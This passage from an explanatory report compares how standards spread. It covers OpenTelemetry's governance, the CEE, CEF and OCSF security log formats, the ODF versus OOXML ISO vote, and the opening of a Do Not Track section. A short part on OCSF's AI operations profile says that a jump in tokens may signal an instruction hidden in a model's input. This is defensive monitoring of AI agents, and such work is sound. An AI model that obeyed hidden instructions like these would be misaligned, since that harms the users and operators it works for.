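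Dynatrace had more at stake because it sells a monitoring agent (unrelated to AI agents), which customers install alongside their software to collect data automatically. Replacing it across hundreds of servers is slow and risky, which discourages customers from leaving. Datadog also had its own collection software.

Two things probably made joining worthwhile for these incumbents. First, once library authors began to build in OpenTelemetry, a vendor that couldn't read it would have shown its customers incomplete traces. Second, vendors could keep the most profitable part of their business. Virtualization Review's *OpenTelemetry Pushes Deeper into Cloud Observability* (2026) describes OpenTelemetry as producing and moving the data while vendors sell storage, dashboards, alerts and analysis. In Cloud Native Now's *KubeCon 2023*, McLean said that vendors almost never wanted to compete on supporting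 yet another agent or environment.

McLean was speaking as a founder of the project, and the incumbents have not published what they expected to lose. But they gave up some lock-in from collection and kept the lock-in from dashboards and stored data, which fits the explanation.

### Who runs the project

A nine-member Governance Committee sets OpenTelemetry's priorities and decides who can vote. Under the project's charter, as revised in September 2024, no company may hold more than two seats. If an acquisition gives a company a third seat, one of its members must resign within 28 days, or the company loses all its seats. Candidates need endorsements from people at three different companies and may not use their employer's brand to campaign.

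OpenTelemetry's published membership list for the terms ending in 2025 and 2026 includes one person from Splunk and one from Cisco, which had bought Splunk in 2024. Under the rule about acquisitions, both counted toward Cisco's limit, and together they reached it. Seven of the nine members worked for companies that sell monitoring products, if Microsoft counts as one. The other two worked for Apple and Skyscanner, which are mainly users.

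The Technical Committee has more direct power over the format because it approves changes to the specifications. Its members have no fixed terms and choose new members themselves, by a majority of more than two-thirds. OpenTelemetry's technical charter limits any one employer to a quarter of the seats. The maintainers of each part of the project make day-to-day decisions, and neither charter limits how many maintainers a company may employ.

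In its application for graduation, the CNCF's highest maturity level, OpenTelemetry (2025) reported more than 120 maintainers from over 15 companies and contributions from more than 150 companies a month. No single vendor therefore runs the project alone, but the figures don't measure how evenly the work is spread. Duggan, an engineer who is otherwise critical of OpenTelemetry, has never sensed that it strongly preferred one vendor, even though vendors employ most of the maintainers.

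OpenTelemetry gives voting rights mainly to contributors. Twenty contributions in the past year are enough, and even a comment counts. Large users that contribute nothing can ask for an exception, limited to one vote per organisation. In October 2026, ten candidates stood for four seats on the Governance Committee (OpenTelemetry, 2026). According to OpenTelemetry's *Announcing the 2026 Governance Committee Election Results* (2026), 345 of the 836 eligible people voted, or 41 per cent, up from 39 per cent the year before. The incumbents from Datadog and Microsoft stood again, but those from Apple and Splunk did not.

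These rules make it hard to take control of the project through votes. They do much less to represent customers, who mostly rely on being able to switch vendors.

### How widely companies use it

The CNCF accepted OpenTelemetry as an early-stage project in 2019, promoted it in 2021 and graduated it on 21 May 2026. The requirements for graduation include real users, working governance, an independent security audit and stable APIs. *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports over 12,000 contributors from more than 2,800 companies since the project began. It lists Alibaba, Anthropic, Bloomberg and Capital One among the users.

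The same announcement reports 1.36 billion downloads of the JavaScript API package in twelve months and 1.3 billion of the Python one. These downloads are better evidence that library authors have adopted OpenTelemetry than that companies are using the traces. Automated systems download packages again each time they build a program, and other libraries bring in the API whether or not anyone wants traces. The API records nothing until someone installs and configures the software behind it.

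Surveys come closer to measuring use. OpenTelemetry cites the CNCF's 2024 survey, in which nearly half of responding companies had adopted the project. Those companies already used cloud-native software, so the share among all companies is presumably lower.

OpenTelemetry does well on one test of a successful format, adoption, and it has outlived the two projects it replaced. It is less clear how easily an outsider could compare records from different companies, because that depends on the semantic conventions, which have developed slowly.

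### Complaints from users and maintainers

OpenTelemetry's own Governance Committee has said that the project's complexity and instability hinder its use. Settings can stop working after a minor update, and some performance problems appear only at large scale. As a result, many teams have delayed or reduced their use of it. Duggan complains that "experimental" labels are everywhere and that there are roughly six ways to do any one task.

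Part of the instability comes from the semantic conventions, which set the names used in the data. The names have to suit many storage systems, so people argue over them for a long time, and libraries that depend on unfinished conventions stay in pre-release versions. The committee wants to let a library count as stable even if the names in its data may still change. It would also let other organisations publish their own conventions on top of a common core. This should speed things up, but two organisations could then describe the same event differently, which is the problem the conventions were supposed to solve.

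OpenTelemetry may also have too few maintainers. In October 2026 a member of its Technical Committee argued that the project's main constraint was maintainers, rather than ideas, code or adoption (OpenTelemetry, 2026). That same month the project stopped updating its public lists of vendors and adopters while it considered whether to keep them, citing maintainers' limited time (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Vendors pay many of the maintainers, so the project depends on those companies continuing to fund shared work.

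Customers also have reason to check what a vendor means by "support", because a product can accept OTLP and still work best with data from the vendor's own agent. Dynatrace has argued that its agent can collect data where OpenTelemetry's method fails, and that it can update the agent within hours without customers redeploying their applications. Those may be real advantages, but a customer who relies on them is tied to Dynatrace again.

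Datadog has also kept its own libraries, but it is moving some of its work into the common project. In April 2026, it announced plans to move its tracing integrations for the Go programming language to an OpenTelemetry tool (Datadog, 2026). Go programs are hard to instrument once they are compiled, so the tool adds the tracing code during compilation. Building this is expensive, and few customers would choose a monitoring product because of it, so rivals can easily share it.

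## Security logs: the abandoned Common Event Expression and its successors

Security teams were looking for a common log format long before OpenTelemetry existed, because they search records from firewalls, servers and web applications whose makers each describe events differently. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, worked for years on a shared format called Common Event Expression (CEE) but stopped in 2013 without finishing it. Security teams used vendors' own formats instead. A group of companies launched the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) in 2022, and it has already got further than CEE did.

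### One failed login, three records

Suppose an attacker is guessing the password of Marta, who works at Ana's online shop. Within a minute the attacker tries the shop's remote-access gateway, its file server and its web-based accounting software, and fails each time. Three invented products might log this as follows:

```
gateway      user=marta srcip=203.0.113.7 action=deny reason=bad_password
file server  Logon failure. Account: SHOP\marta  Source address: 203.0.113.7
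accounting   {"actor":"marta@shop.example","client_ip":"203.0.113.7","ok":false}
```

A person can see the pattern at once, but a program that should raise an alarm after three failures from one address first has to map `srcip`, `Source address` and `client_ip` to one field, and `deny`, `Logon failure` and `"ok":false` to one outcome.

Companies buy security information and event management (SIEM) software to make such connections. The SIEM vendor writes a connector, a small mapping program, for each product whose logs customers want to read. If five SIEM vendors each support the same 20 products, they need 100 connectors. With a common format, each product would need one mapping into it and each SIEM one out of it, for a total of 25 mappings. Raffael Marty, who took part in CEE, argued in *Common Event Expression* that vendors should build better analysis instead of spending time on connectors.

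### What CEE tried to standardise

MITRE's *CEE Overview*, from August 2012, divides the work of standardizing logs into several parts, including a field dictionary that would give each kind of fact a single name. For example, an IP address might appear as "ip", "ip address", "ip_address" or "ipaddress" depending on the operating system, and the dictionary would make one of these the standard.

A taxonomy did the same for events, describing each one by an action, the object of the action and the result. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, "user login", "user logon" and "user authentication" would count as one type of event, so a single search would find all three of Marta's records.

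The log syntax set out how to write the record down, in either JSON or XML, two common text formats for structured data. Going by the sample in NXLog's *Common Event Expression (CEE)*, part of the gateway's record might have looked like this:

```
@cee: {"host":"gateway","time":"2012-06-04T09:15:22+01:00",
       "action":"login","object":"account","status":"failure"}
```

For the last part, log transport, MITRE listed what a protocol for sending records must do. It worked out the details for only one, an encrypted version of syslog, the protocol that most network equipment has used since the 1980s.

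MITRE kept these parts separate because it thought earlier standards had failed by combining them. It believed the biggest obstacle for two of them, IDMEF and XDAS, was that they required XML. The separation let companies choose a format, but it also meant that two conforming products could write different ones, such as JSON and XML. MITRE expected translation between the two to be trivial because the field names would match.

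CEE's designers never finished the rules on which facts a product must log, so a gateway could have used every field name correctly and still left out the attacker's address. The designers also expected industries to extend the core vocabulary with "profiles", but MITRE warned that if each operating system maker wrote its own profile, there would still be no shared vocabulary.

### Seven years of drafts

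Chuvakin (2011), a member of the CEE board, blogged about the project as it progressed. The board published a white paper in June 2008, and he said getting it approved took longer than the work itself. In August 2009 MITRE hoped to have a final proposal by the end of the year. A year later, a project update said that CEE was not dead. The first public description of its architecture followed that month, after the team had worked towards it for nearly five years.

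Work sped up somewhat after that. MITRE's *CEE 2011 News (Archive)* (2011) records a fuller set of specifications, numbered 0.6, and new board members from the security company McAfee and from NIST, the US standards agency. Version 1.0-beta1 came out in August 2012. MITRE's *CEE Discussion List* shows that around this time members were voting on whether field names should be flat or hierarchical (roughly, `source_ip` or `source.ip`). One thread about giving each event a unique identifier drew 55 replies.

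The board's last minutes on that list date from November 2012. According to a notice that had appeared on the project's website by May 2013, reproduced in MITRE's *News and Events* (2012), an unnamed US government sponsor had changed its priorities and withdrawn its funding. MITRE did not expect the funding to resume and had stopped all work.

That is the only documented cause of CEE's abandonment. MITRE explained the end of a training course in 2013 in almost the same words, so the sponsor may have been cutting several projects at once, or MITRE may have been using a stock phrase. In either case, the explanation doesn't show what the sponsor thought of CEE.

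After work on CEE stopped, MITRE offered to hand over the specifications, the intellectual property and the web address to anyone willing to continue. *Common Event Expression* (2014) still carried the offer when MITRE last updated it in November 2014. In June 2016, Evan (2016) asked on a mailing list for logging software whether any major group was working on standard field names now that CEE had stopped. If the companies involved had badly needed CEE, one of them could have taken it over with some staff time.

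People have also blamed CEE's failure on slow approvals, too many optional parts and a vocabulary that could never be complete. A commenter called dlang (2011) made the last point in *That newfangled Journal thing* while CEE was still active, noting that a committee can only standardise events that people have already thought of. These are plausible weaknesses, but nobody has shown that any of them led the sponsor to stop funding CEE.

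Vendor capture is another possible explanation for CEE's failure. MITRE cites a 2012 article that names Cisco, HP, McAfee, Microsoft and NIST as participants. HP by then owned ArcSight, a SIEM vendor with a rival format, so it had a motive to let CEE drift. However, according to MITRE's *CEE Board*, each organisation could have at most two members on the board, which had an advisory role. In his posts, Chuvakin attributes the delays to approvals and hard technical questions, and does not accuse any vendor of obstruction.

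Some participants had hoped that legal requirements would encourage adoption. Chuvakin wrote in 2009 that the government might eventually mandate which logs organisations keep, through EMAP, a NIST programme that included CEE. EMAP did not hold its first developer workshop until August 2011, and CEE lost its funding less than two years later.

### ArcSight's format and its ready-made reader

ArcSight had announced its Common Event Format (CEF) in August 2006. The first seven companies to support it were all existing ArcSight partners, as Wilson (2006), in *Standard Could Unify Security Apps*, reported at the time. The gateway's record in this format might be:

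```
CEF:0|ExampleCo|Gateway|2.1|17|Login failed|5|src=203.0.113.7 duser=marta
```

The first part is a header of seven fields separated by vertical bars: the format version, the vendor, the product, the product version, a code for the type of event, a readable name and a severity. The vendor can then add as many name-value pairs as it likes. A programmer could add support for the format to a product quickly, and Wilson quotes an ArcSight manager saying that some developers were surprised by how simple it was.

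CEF leaves the meaning of events largely to vendors. ExampleCo chose the code 17 and the words "Login failed", and the maker of the file server might choose 4 and "Bad password". OpenText's *Implementing ArcSight Common Event Format (CEF)* (2024) says that no central authority manages vendor and product names. CEF also has six spare text fields, `cs1` to `cs6`, for data that fits no other field, and vendors write the labels for these themselves. So CEF solves the problem of finding the attacker's address but only partly solves that of recognising a failed login.

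Security vendors had a good reason to support ArcSight's Common Event Format (CEF). Customers who already used ArcSight wanted their next firewall to work with it, and a firewall maker could meet that demand by supporting CEF, without waiting for other vendors. In 2009 the security company Cyber-Ark announced its CEF certification when it joined ArcSight's partner programme, according to Dark Reading's *Cyber-Ark Joins ArcSight EnterpriseView Partner Program* (2009). The certification process later included marketing support and access to a working ArcSight system for testing, according to Micro Focus' *What is CEF?*

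Competitors could then use CEF to win customers from ArcSight. *NitroSecurity Delivers Real-Time Monitoring and Analysis for Emerging Common Event Format (CEF)* (2009) advertised a rival SIEM that could read CEF and run either alone or beside the customer's existing one. That made it easier to leave ArcSight, but it also gave product makers another reason to output logs in CEF. The format has stayed in use through three changes of owner, from ArcSight to HP, Micro Focus and OpenText. Microsoft, whose Sentinel product competes with ArcSight, calls CEF an industry standard.

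Other vendors' formats did less well. Munshi (2007), in *Taming Event Log Chaos*, compared four candidates: CEE, CEF, the Open Group's XDAS and eIQnetworks' Open Log Format (OLF). OLF had six named supporters and CEF originally had seven, so the number of launch partners hardly distinguished them. A later list of popular formats from Comcast Technology Solutions includes CEF but not OLF. Munshi made the reasonable but mistaken guess that CEE and XDAS had the best chance of helping administrators, because non-profit bodies sponsored them and groups of contributors wrote them.

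### OCSF and the cloud companies

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and the log-analysis software maker Splunk led the launch of OCSF at the Black Hat security conference in August 2022. *Tech companies launch cyber framework to establish common taxonomy for information sharing* (Friedman, 2022) lists 15 other companies involved, including CrowdStrike, IBM, Okta and Palo Alto Networks. They built on a schema that Broadcom contributed and that its Symantec business already used.

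OCSF has a dictionary of attributes, as CEE did, and sorts events into classes, which it groups into categories. A profile adds a set of attributes to several classes at once, and an extension lets a vendor add its own. All three of Marta's records would become an event of the class "authentication", shortened here:

```
{"category_uid": 3, "class_uid": 3002, "activity_id": 1, "status_id": 2,
 "user": {"name": "marta"}, "src_endpoint": {"ip": "203.0.113.7"}}
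```

The numbers stand for identity and access management, authentication, logon and failure. An analyst can search for class 3002 with status 2 and get failed logins from every product, whatever each vendor called them. But the accounting software still identifies Marta by her email address, so somebody has to record that the address belongs to the same person.

OCSF leaves open how companies collect, move and store the data, whereas CEE's designers had also tried to cover transport. Amazon's Security Lake gathers a customer's security logs in one place. Splunk's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Gains Momentum* describes it as the first such service built on OCSF. Any company that wanted its data in Security Lake now had a reason to learn the format.

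The first full version of OCSF followed in August 2023, a year after the launch. In November 2024 the companies moved OCSF to the Linux Foundation, which also hosts OpenTelemetry. Bly (2024), in *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Joins the Linux Foundation*, reported over 900 contributors and 200 participating organisations. By March 2026 AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reported more than 1,280 contributors but still 200 organisations. Neither figure measures how many companies use OCSF data.

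According to VentureBeat's *OCSF explained*, a guest article from April 2026, Palo Alto Networks can send its logs to Security Lake in OCSF, and CrowdStrike's SIEM is meant to read the format. Much of this exchange depends on converting logs from other formats. AWS converts its own logs into OCSF, and Splunk sells tools that convert other companies' logs. The mappings that SIEM vendors used to write have moved closer to the source, where one vendor can write them once for all its customers, but information that doesn't fit the common schema can still be lost in the conversion.

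Governments may eventually add some pressure to adopt OCSF. AWS wrote that member states of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, had supported OCSF in December 2025 and that ratification as an international standard would follow by June 2026. The standard was still a draft in late August, when *X.icd-schemas* (2026) proposed a tenth revision to bring the ITU's text into line with OCSF 1.9.0. Russia had submitted *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (2026) the day before. If ratified, the standard would be binding only where a government wrote it into its own rules.

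### What OCSF records about AI

OCSF's members have also been adapting it to AI agents, whose mistakes can be security events. According to VentureBeat, versions 1.5 to 1.7 help investigators follow an assistant's tool calls and see who had access to the systems it reached. Version 1.8, from March 2026, added a profile for AI operations that records details of the model, the role of each message and the number of tokens used. A jump in tokens might mean that someone has hidden a long instruction in the model's input.

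A vendor can adopt this profile and still record very little. Tenzir's *AI Operation* lists two attributes, a recommended one that describes the model and an optional one that describes the messages. If the refund agent at Ana's shop filled in only the first, a security team could find every event that involved a particular model but could not reconstruct what Ana or the agent wrote.

### Elastic gives its schema to OpenTelemetry

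Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine, published its Elastic Common Schema (ECS) in 2019 so that customers could store logs from many sources with the same field names. In April 2023 it donated ECS to OpenTelemetry, and the two announced that they would merge it with OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions into a single schema.

The merger has gone field by field. By November 2023, when OpenTelemetry declared its conventions for web requests stable, it had replaced its own `http.method` with the ECS name, `http.request.method`. Many security fields are harder to reconcile. For example, ECS's `source.ip` field holds only an IP address, while OpenTelemetry's `source.address` may hold a domain name, so a program that copies `source.address` into `source.ip` can produce an invalid record. Elastic was still publishing separate versions of ECS in 2025, and customers who had built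 dashboards on the old names had little reason to switch quickly.

OCSF remains outside this merger. According to AWS, its maintainers have started working with OpenTelemetry's to combine security data with the operational data that developers use. VirtualMetric's *field formats* lists at least seven common log formats, including OCSF, ECS, CEF and two used by Microsoft. It also lists Splunk's older Common Information Model, although Splunk helped found OCSF.

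### Why CEE stalled and the others spread

| | CEE | CEF | OCSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fields, event types, syntax, transport | Fields and syntax | Fields and event types |
| Main backer | One US government organisation | ArcSight and its later owners | AWS, Splunk and other vendors |
| Early reader | Open-source logging tools | ArcSight's own SIEM | Amazon Security Lake |
| First usable version | Still in beta after about seven years | At launch | A year after launch |

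CEE's broad scope probably slowed it down, but a narrow scope doesn't guarantee success. IDMEF covered only intrusion alerts, and Dark Reading's *Do we need logging standards* (2012) says almost nobody adopted it. OCSF, by contrast, covered event types, a subject CEE's board had argued about for years. OCSF's founders may have avoided some of those arguments because they could edit Symantec's working schema.

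A large product that reads the format looks more important. ArcSight's customers gave vendors a reason to adopt CEF, and its simple text format made it easy to support. CEE never gave vendors a comparable reason. Red Hat led a project called Lumberjack to implement CEE in 2012, with the makers of two widely used logging programs, but Cisco, HP and Microsoft could sit on CEE's board without changing what their products wrote. Cribl's *three new standards compound security engineering challenges* cites a survey in which 77 per cent of security professionals wanted vendors to support open standards, but vendors can ignore a survey answer more easily than a lost sale.

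Timing may also have helped OCSF. In 2012 the analyst Andrew Hay wrote in Dark Reading that he expected network equipment makers to stay with syslog. He warned developers that adopting an unratified format could cut their products off from customers' monitoring systems. By 2022 many customers kept their logs with a cloud provider that could convert them.

The work saved by easier mapping is hard to judge. AWS says that connecting a new log source can take hours with OCSF and AWS services where it once took weeks, but it sells those services and gives no measurements. CEF did not eliminate mapping, since Microsoft still publishes a table for translating CEF's field names into the ones Sentinel uses.

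Funding is the only factor with a documented effect, because CEE stopped when its funding ended. With more money, CEE might still have produced a finished standard that vendors ignored. The successful formats don't show whether funding alone is enough, because in each case the same company paid for much of the work and owned the product that read the result. Amazon, for example, brought staff, a place to store the data and customers who were already moving to the cloud. Separating the effect of funding from that of product support would require a format with steady funding but no large product behind it, or one that a large product reads but nobody pays to maintain.

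## Office documents: ODF, OOXML and the contested ISO vote

In the early 2000s most offices used Microsoft Office, and Microsoft controlled its file format. In 2005 Massachusetts tried to loosen that control by requiring state agencies to use a rival format that any company could implement. Microsoft responded by seeking international approval for a format of its own. It won approval in 2008, on the second attempt, amid accusations that its business partners had packed national committees.

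### Why old files tied customers to Office

A text document contains words and layout instructions, which programs can interpret differently. When a different program opens the file, bullet points may shift and tables may lose their proportions, as Vignoli explains in *Why ODF is the only document format compatible with digital sovereignty* (2026). He writes for The Document Foundation, which backs LibreOffice, a free competitor to Microsoft Office.

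For years, competitors had to learn Microsoft's DOC format mainly by studying the files that Word produced. An office with ten years of contracts in DOC therefore took a risk if it changed programs. Its suppliers and clients would also keep sending it DOC files, another reason to stay with Word.

The OpenDocument Format (ODF) stores text, spreadsheets and presentations as XML inside a compressed file, and anyone can read the specification and write a program that uses it. ODF grew out of the file format of OpenOffice.org, a free office suite. OASIS, an industry consortium, approved ODF in May 2005, and ISO approved it in November 2006. Two of ODF's main supporters, IBM and Sun Microsystems, competed with Microsoft.

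### Massachusetts requires ODF

On 21 September 2005, after 20 months of discussion, the Massachusetts Information Technology Division adopted a policy requiring the state's executive agencies to save their documents in ODF or PDF. Updegrove (2005), a lawyer whose firm represents OASIS, described Massachusetts as the first jurisdiction in the world with such a rule. The Division wanted to avoid lock-in and to keep public records readable if a vendor changed or abandoned its software.

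Microsoft Office could not save files in ODF. The draft policy gave government workers until 1 January 2007 to switch to software that could, according to InternetNews' *Open Season in Massachusetts*. Microsoft would lose its sales to the state unless it supported ODF or the state changed the policy. One state's orders mattered little to a company of that size, but other governments could copy the rule.

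The Massachusetts State Auditor's *Report on the Examination of the Information Technology Division's Policy* (2007) finds merit in open formats but very little planning behind the policy. The Division had promised savings of $26 million, a figure its chief information officer had calculated without the finance staff. The calculation included the $8.5 million cost of replacing old computers only under the Microsoft option. Including it under both options reduced the saving to $17.5 million.

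Accessibility was the harder problem. The open-source office suites did not work properly with the assistive technology some disabled employees relied on. Disability groups and a state agency had warned of this, but the Division did not confirm it until eight months after adopting the policy. In August 2006 it announced that agencies could keep Microsoft Office and add a plug-in to translate files into ODF, and it moved the deadline to June 2007. It also said that only "selected documents" had to be in ODF, but more than a year and a half after adopting the policy, it had still not decided which ones.

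A plug-in let agencies comply while still using Office. In 2007 the state proposed adding Microsoft's new format to its approved list. Microsoft welcomed the proposal in *Open XML- Denmark, now Massachusetts* as a gain for choice and competition. Shah and Kesan (2009) conclude in *Running code as part of an open standards policy* that the benefits Massachusetts expected never emerged. They attribute this to a lack of "running code", meaning several independent programs that implement a standard and work with one another. The auditor's findings fit that explanation, since in 2005 the state had no ODF program that all its employees could use.

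### Microsoft takes its format to Ecma

Late in 2005 Microsoft submitted 2,000 pages of documentation for Office Open XML (OOXML) to Ecma International, an industry association in Geneva. OOXML is the format of files ending in .docx, .xlsx and .pptx. Like ODF, it consists of XML in a compressed file, but the two describe the same things differently. Here is the word "urgent" in bold, slightly simplified:

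```
ODF     <text:span text:style-name="T1">urgent</text:span>
        (another part of the file defines style T1 as bold)
OOXML   <w:r><w:rPr><w:b/></w:rPr><w:t>urgent</w:t></w:r>
```

Germany's Fraunhofer Society compared ODF and OOXML and found that many features of simple documents translate well between them, while other features are difficult or even impossible to translate.

Ecma's committee had to produce a standard "fully compatible" with Microsoft's submission. Two Microsoft employees chaired it, although Apple, Novell, the British Library and the US Library of Congress also took part. The text had grown to about 6,000 pages by the time Ecma approved it in December 2006. Only IBM voted against it. Microsoft had found a friendly body, in Lerner and Tirole's sense, because the committee could document and extend Microsoft's design but couldn't replace it.

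ISO approval mattered more. *Office XML Loses Initial ISO Vote* (Helm, 2007) pointed out that approval would put OOXML level with ODF and give Microsoft an answer to Office's critics in the public sector.

### Two ballots

Ecma used ISO's fast track, which starts from a text that another body has already finished. National standards bodies first look for contradictions with existing standards, then vote and send comments. They then meet to deal with the comments, and may change their votes afterwards.

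A draft had to pass two tests, one counting only the votes of countries that participate in the joint information technology committee of ISO and its sister body, the IEC, and the other counting the votes of all national bodies. Neither test counted abstentions. In September 2007, 87 countries responded, with 51 in favour, 18 against and 18 abstaining.

| Test | Threshold | September 2007 | March 2008 |
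|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | At least 66.66% | 53% (17 of 32) | 75% |
| All national votes against | At most 25% | 26% (18 of 69) | 14% |

OOXML therefore failed both tests. Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) reproduces ISO's announcement of the result. OOXML was five votes short on the first test and had one vote too many against it on the second.

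The countries had sent in 3,500 comments, which Ecma reduced to 1,027 distinct ones. In February 2008 delegates had five days in Geneva to settle them. They discussed about a fifth of the changes Ecma proposed and voted on the rest by filling in a form. National bodies then had 30 days to reconsider their votes, and by the deadline of 29 March the draft had passed both tests, according to ISO (2008).

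The two sides described the result differently. Microsoft's *Ecma Office Open XML Document Format Appears to Win Approval* (2008) stressed that 86 per cent of the national bodies voting were in favour. *News flash* (2008), from the pro-ODF group OpenDoc Society, called the support minimal and listed China, India, Brazil, Canada and South Africa among the countries opposed.

### How strong the evidence of capture is

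The best-documented case comes from Sweden. The Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) allowed any organisation that paid the fee to join its committee and vote. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reports that 23 did so shortly before the August 2007 vote, some only the day before. The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007) describes Microsoft partners among the newcomers. The committee approved OOXML by 25 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions. If all 23 newcomers voted yes, the existing members opposed it by 6 votes to 2.

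An email also emerged in which a Microsoft employee offered two partners "marketing contributions" if they joined and voted. Microsoft said that the employee had broken company policy, and that it had told both partners to ignore the message and informed SIS, according to Neowin's *Swedes invalidate OOXML vote over fraud allegations*. SIS annulled the vote on the narrower ground that one participant had voted twice, when the rules allowed each organisation one vote, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*. SIS later required members to take part in a committee's work before voting.

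Norway's committee grew from six or seven members to 30. All the original members wanted to vote no, and so did a majority of the enlarged committee in 2008, but the administrators of the national standards body changed Norway's vote to yes. Thirteen of the 23 people then on the committee resigned that October, and most of those who resigned had links to the open-source movement.

*OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) reports that eleven countries changed their voting class at the last minute before the first ballot. Becoming a participating member gave a country a say in the two-thirds test. Some of the new participants may have upgraded because they had a real interest in office documents, but the timing looks suspicious.

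These episodes don't show that packing committees decided the outcome. A Swedish yes would not have changed the 2007 result, because 18 of 70 votes would still have been against, which is more than a quarter. In 2008, if about as many participating members voted as before, OOXML would have failed if three of them had voted no instead of yes. Norway, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic all switched from no to yes, so Norway's decision could have mattered in combination with others. But a British court rejected a complaint about the UK vote because it found no arguable breach of procedure, and the Czech body changed its vote after considering the revisions.

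Opponents recruited allies too. IBM lobbied national bodies around the world to reject OOXML, and Deutsche Telekom, another opponent, tried to join the German committee too late to get a vote. The German standards institute concluded that nobody had seriously broken the rules but that the fast track needed changing. That seems about right. Microsoft's partners exploited committees that were cheap to join and had weak safeguards. It is hard to say how many votes this changed.

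Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval. The heads of ISO and the IEC advised against taking the appeals further, saying the process had followed the rules. Quality Digest's *ISO and IEC members OK DIS 29500* (2008) reports that the two organisations' technical boards cleared the standard for publication in August 2008. The dispute was still going in October 2026, when LibreOffice's makers again accused Microsoft of manipulating committees and votes, according to WinFuture's *OOXML-Format* (2026).

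### The case for a second standard

Microsoft and Ecma defended OOXML on technical as well as procedural grounds. Companies and governments already had enormous numbers of Office files and wanted a format that would preserve every detail, including old mistakes. Excel, for example, treats 1900 as a leap year, an error it copied from the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3. Spreadsheets store a date as a count of days, so a program that corrected the error while reading the same numbers would shift almost every date by a day. A format for existing files has to describe such behaviour, even if it looks ugly in a standard.

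Even Sun, a main supporter of ODF, said it supported an ISO standard that gave other programs access to old Office documents, though it voted against the draft in a US committee because it wanted changes. Patrick Durusau, who edited the ODF standard, praised OOXML's development as a model of an open process. Ecma said that standards often overlap and that ODF and OOXML served different needs.

The defence justifies publishing a thorough description of Microsoft's format, but without the government contracts it doesn't fully explain why that description had to become an international standard on a fast track. Massachusetts had pressured Microsoft to support ODF. Once Microsoft's own format was also a standard, a government that asked only for "an open standard" no longer put that pressure on the company.

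### Strict, Transitional and the files in circulation

The version of OOXML that ISO published in November 2008 has two variants, Strict and Transitional. Strict leaves out many features that exist only for old files, while Transitional keeps them so that companies can convert their archives. The names suggest that new documents were meant to move to Strict soon. Office 2013 was the first version that could save Strict files, but it still saved Transitional ones by default, and few users look for such a setting.

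A competitor that supported only Strict would therefore struggle with most of the files its customers received. In Joinup's *complex singularity vs openess* (2014), the LibreOffice developer Michael Meeks says that even Strict would force his colleagues to re-implement huge amounts of detail from Microsoft Office. In Interoperable Europe's *Open source impeded by incompatibilities and inconsistencies in the Office Open XML*, Svante Schubert, who worked on ODF at OASIS, says that a program could implement every mandatory feature and still probably fail on most existing OOXML files, because the specification has so many optional features. Both men worked on rival software, but Microsoft's choice of default supports their point that conforming to the standard doesn't guarantee that a program can open real files.

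ODF had compatibility problems too. In *Lost in Translation*, Shah and Kesan tested how well different programs handled documents in each format. The raw scores for ODF programs ranged from 48 to 151, and they warned that governments could end up tied to the dominant program for either standard. They also found that OOXML programs performed surprisingly well overall. Microsoft quotes that passage in *Interoperability Challenges*. By then, Microsoft had joined the work on ODF and submitted 15 proposals for changing it.

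### What governments asked for later

In July 2014 the UK government chose ODF for documents that people inside and outside government edit together, and PDF or web pages for documents they only read. Office had been able to save ODF files for five years, so departments could follow the policy and keep buying Office. The policy aimed to let citizens edit government forms without Microsoft's software, which was a more modest goal than the one in Massachusetts.

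Germany's IT Planning Council, which coordinates federal and state computing, made a stronger formal commitment in November 2025. It decided that state administrations would support ODF step by step from 1 January 2027, with an evaluation in 2028 (IT-Planungsrat, 2025). The decision is not yet in effect, and "support" is a weak requirement, since an office could arguably comply by learning to open ODF files while still writing DOCX. Interoperable Europe's *German public administration sets 2027 target for nationwide ODF standardisation* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan in the state of Schleswig-Holstein, which is replacing Office with LibreOffice as well as changing the format.

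The council has also been assembling the Deutschland-Stack, a common set of technologies for public administration. IT-Planungsrat's *Deutschland-Stack* (2026) lists ODF among its standards but not OOXML. It also names the areas where Germany has yet to choose a format, including logs, monitoring data and a way to trace how an AI system reached its results. Knebel's *Der Stack wird Pflicht, bevor er fertig ist* ("The Stack becomes mandatory before it is finished", 2026) reports that the council confirmed its course in November 2026.

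Denmark's move away from Microsoft Office fell far short of early reports, which said a whole ministry would abandon it by the end of 2025. The launch was much smaller, and by October 2026 the country had given up on replacing Office for now, according to TechSpot's *Denmark gives up on replacing Microsoft Office, for now* (2026).

### Compatibility with two standards

Users got some of the compatibility they wanted. Most office programs can now open both formats, and a simple letter usually moves between them intact. Competitors also have thousands of pages of documentation for Microsoft's files, where they once had to guess. But how well a program handles complicated documents still depends on how closely it imitates Office, and no approved text can settle that while Office keeps changing. *When a file format moves faster than its standard*, an article on the software listing site TrustList,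 counts 57 revisions since 2009 to Microsoft's notes on how Office extends the standard. The standard's core text dates from 2016.

ODF's supporters hoped that an approved open format would also weaken Microsoft's hold on the market, but this has largely not happened. Even alternatives to Office tend to follow Microsoft's format. *Microsoft 365 Alternative* (Pensler, June 2026) reported that Euro-Office, an open-source suite meant to make Europe less dependent on American software, drew criticism for saving files as OOXML by default when version 1.0 came out. In late November, *Euro-Office and the default format* (Vignoli, 2026) found that users of the desktop version could not change this default. They could still choose ODF each time they saved a file, but it was third in the list.

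## Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control: the same idea without and with legal force

Do Not Track (DNT) was a browser setting that sent websites a one-character signal asking them not to track the user. Most major browsers offered it within a few years of its proposal in 2009, but most websites ignored it. In 2020 a group of privacy researchers and companies designed a nearly identical signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC), which California law requires many businesses to obey. When researchers tested GPC in 2025, just under half of the websites they could check recorded the request correctly.

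### One character in a web request

A browser sends a few lines of text each time it asks a website for a page. If Ana turns on DNT and opens a lamp review on a news site, her browser adds one more line:

```
GET /lamp-review HTTP/1.1
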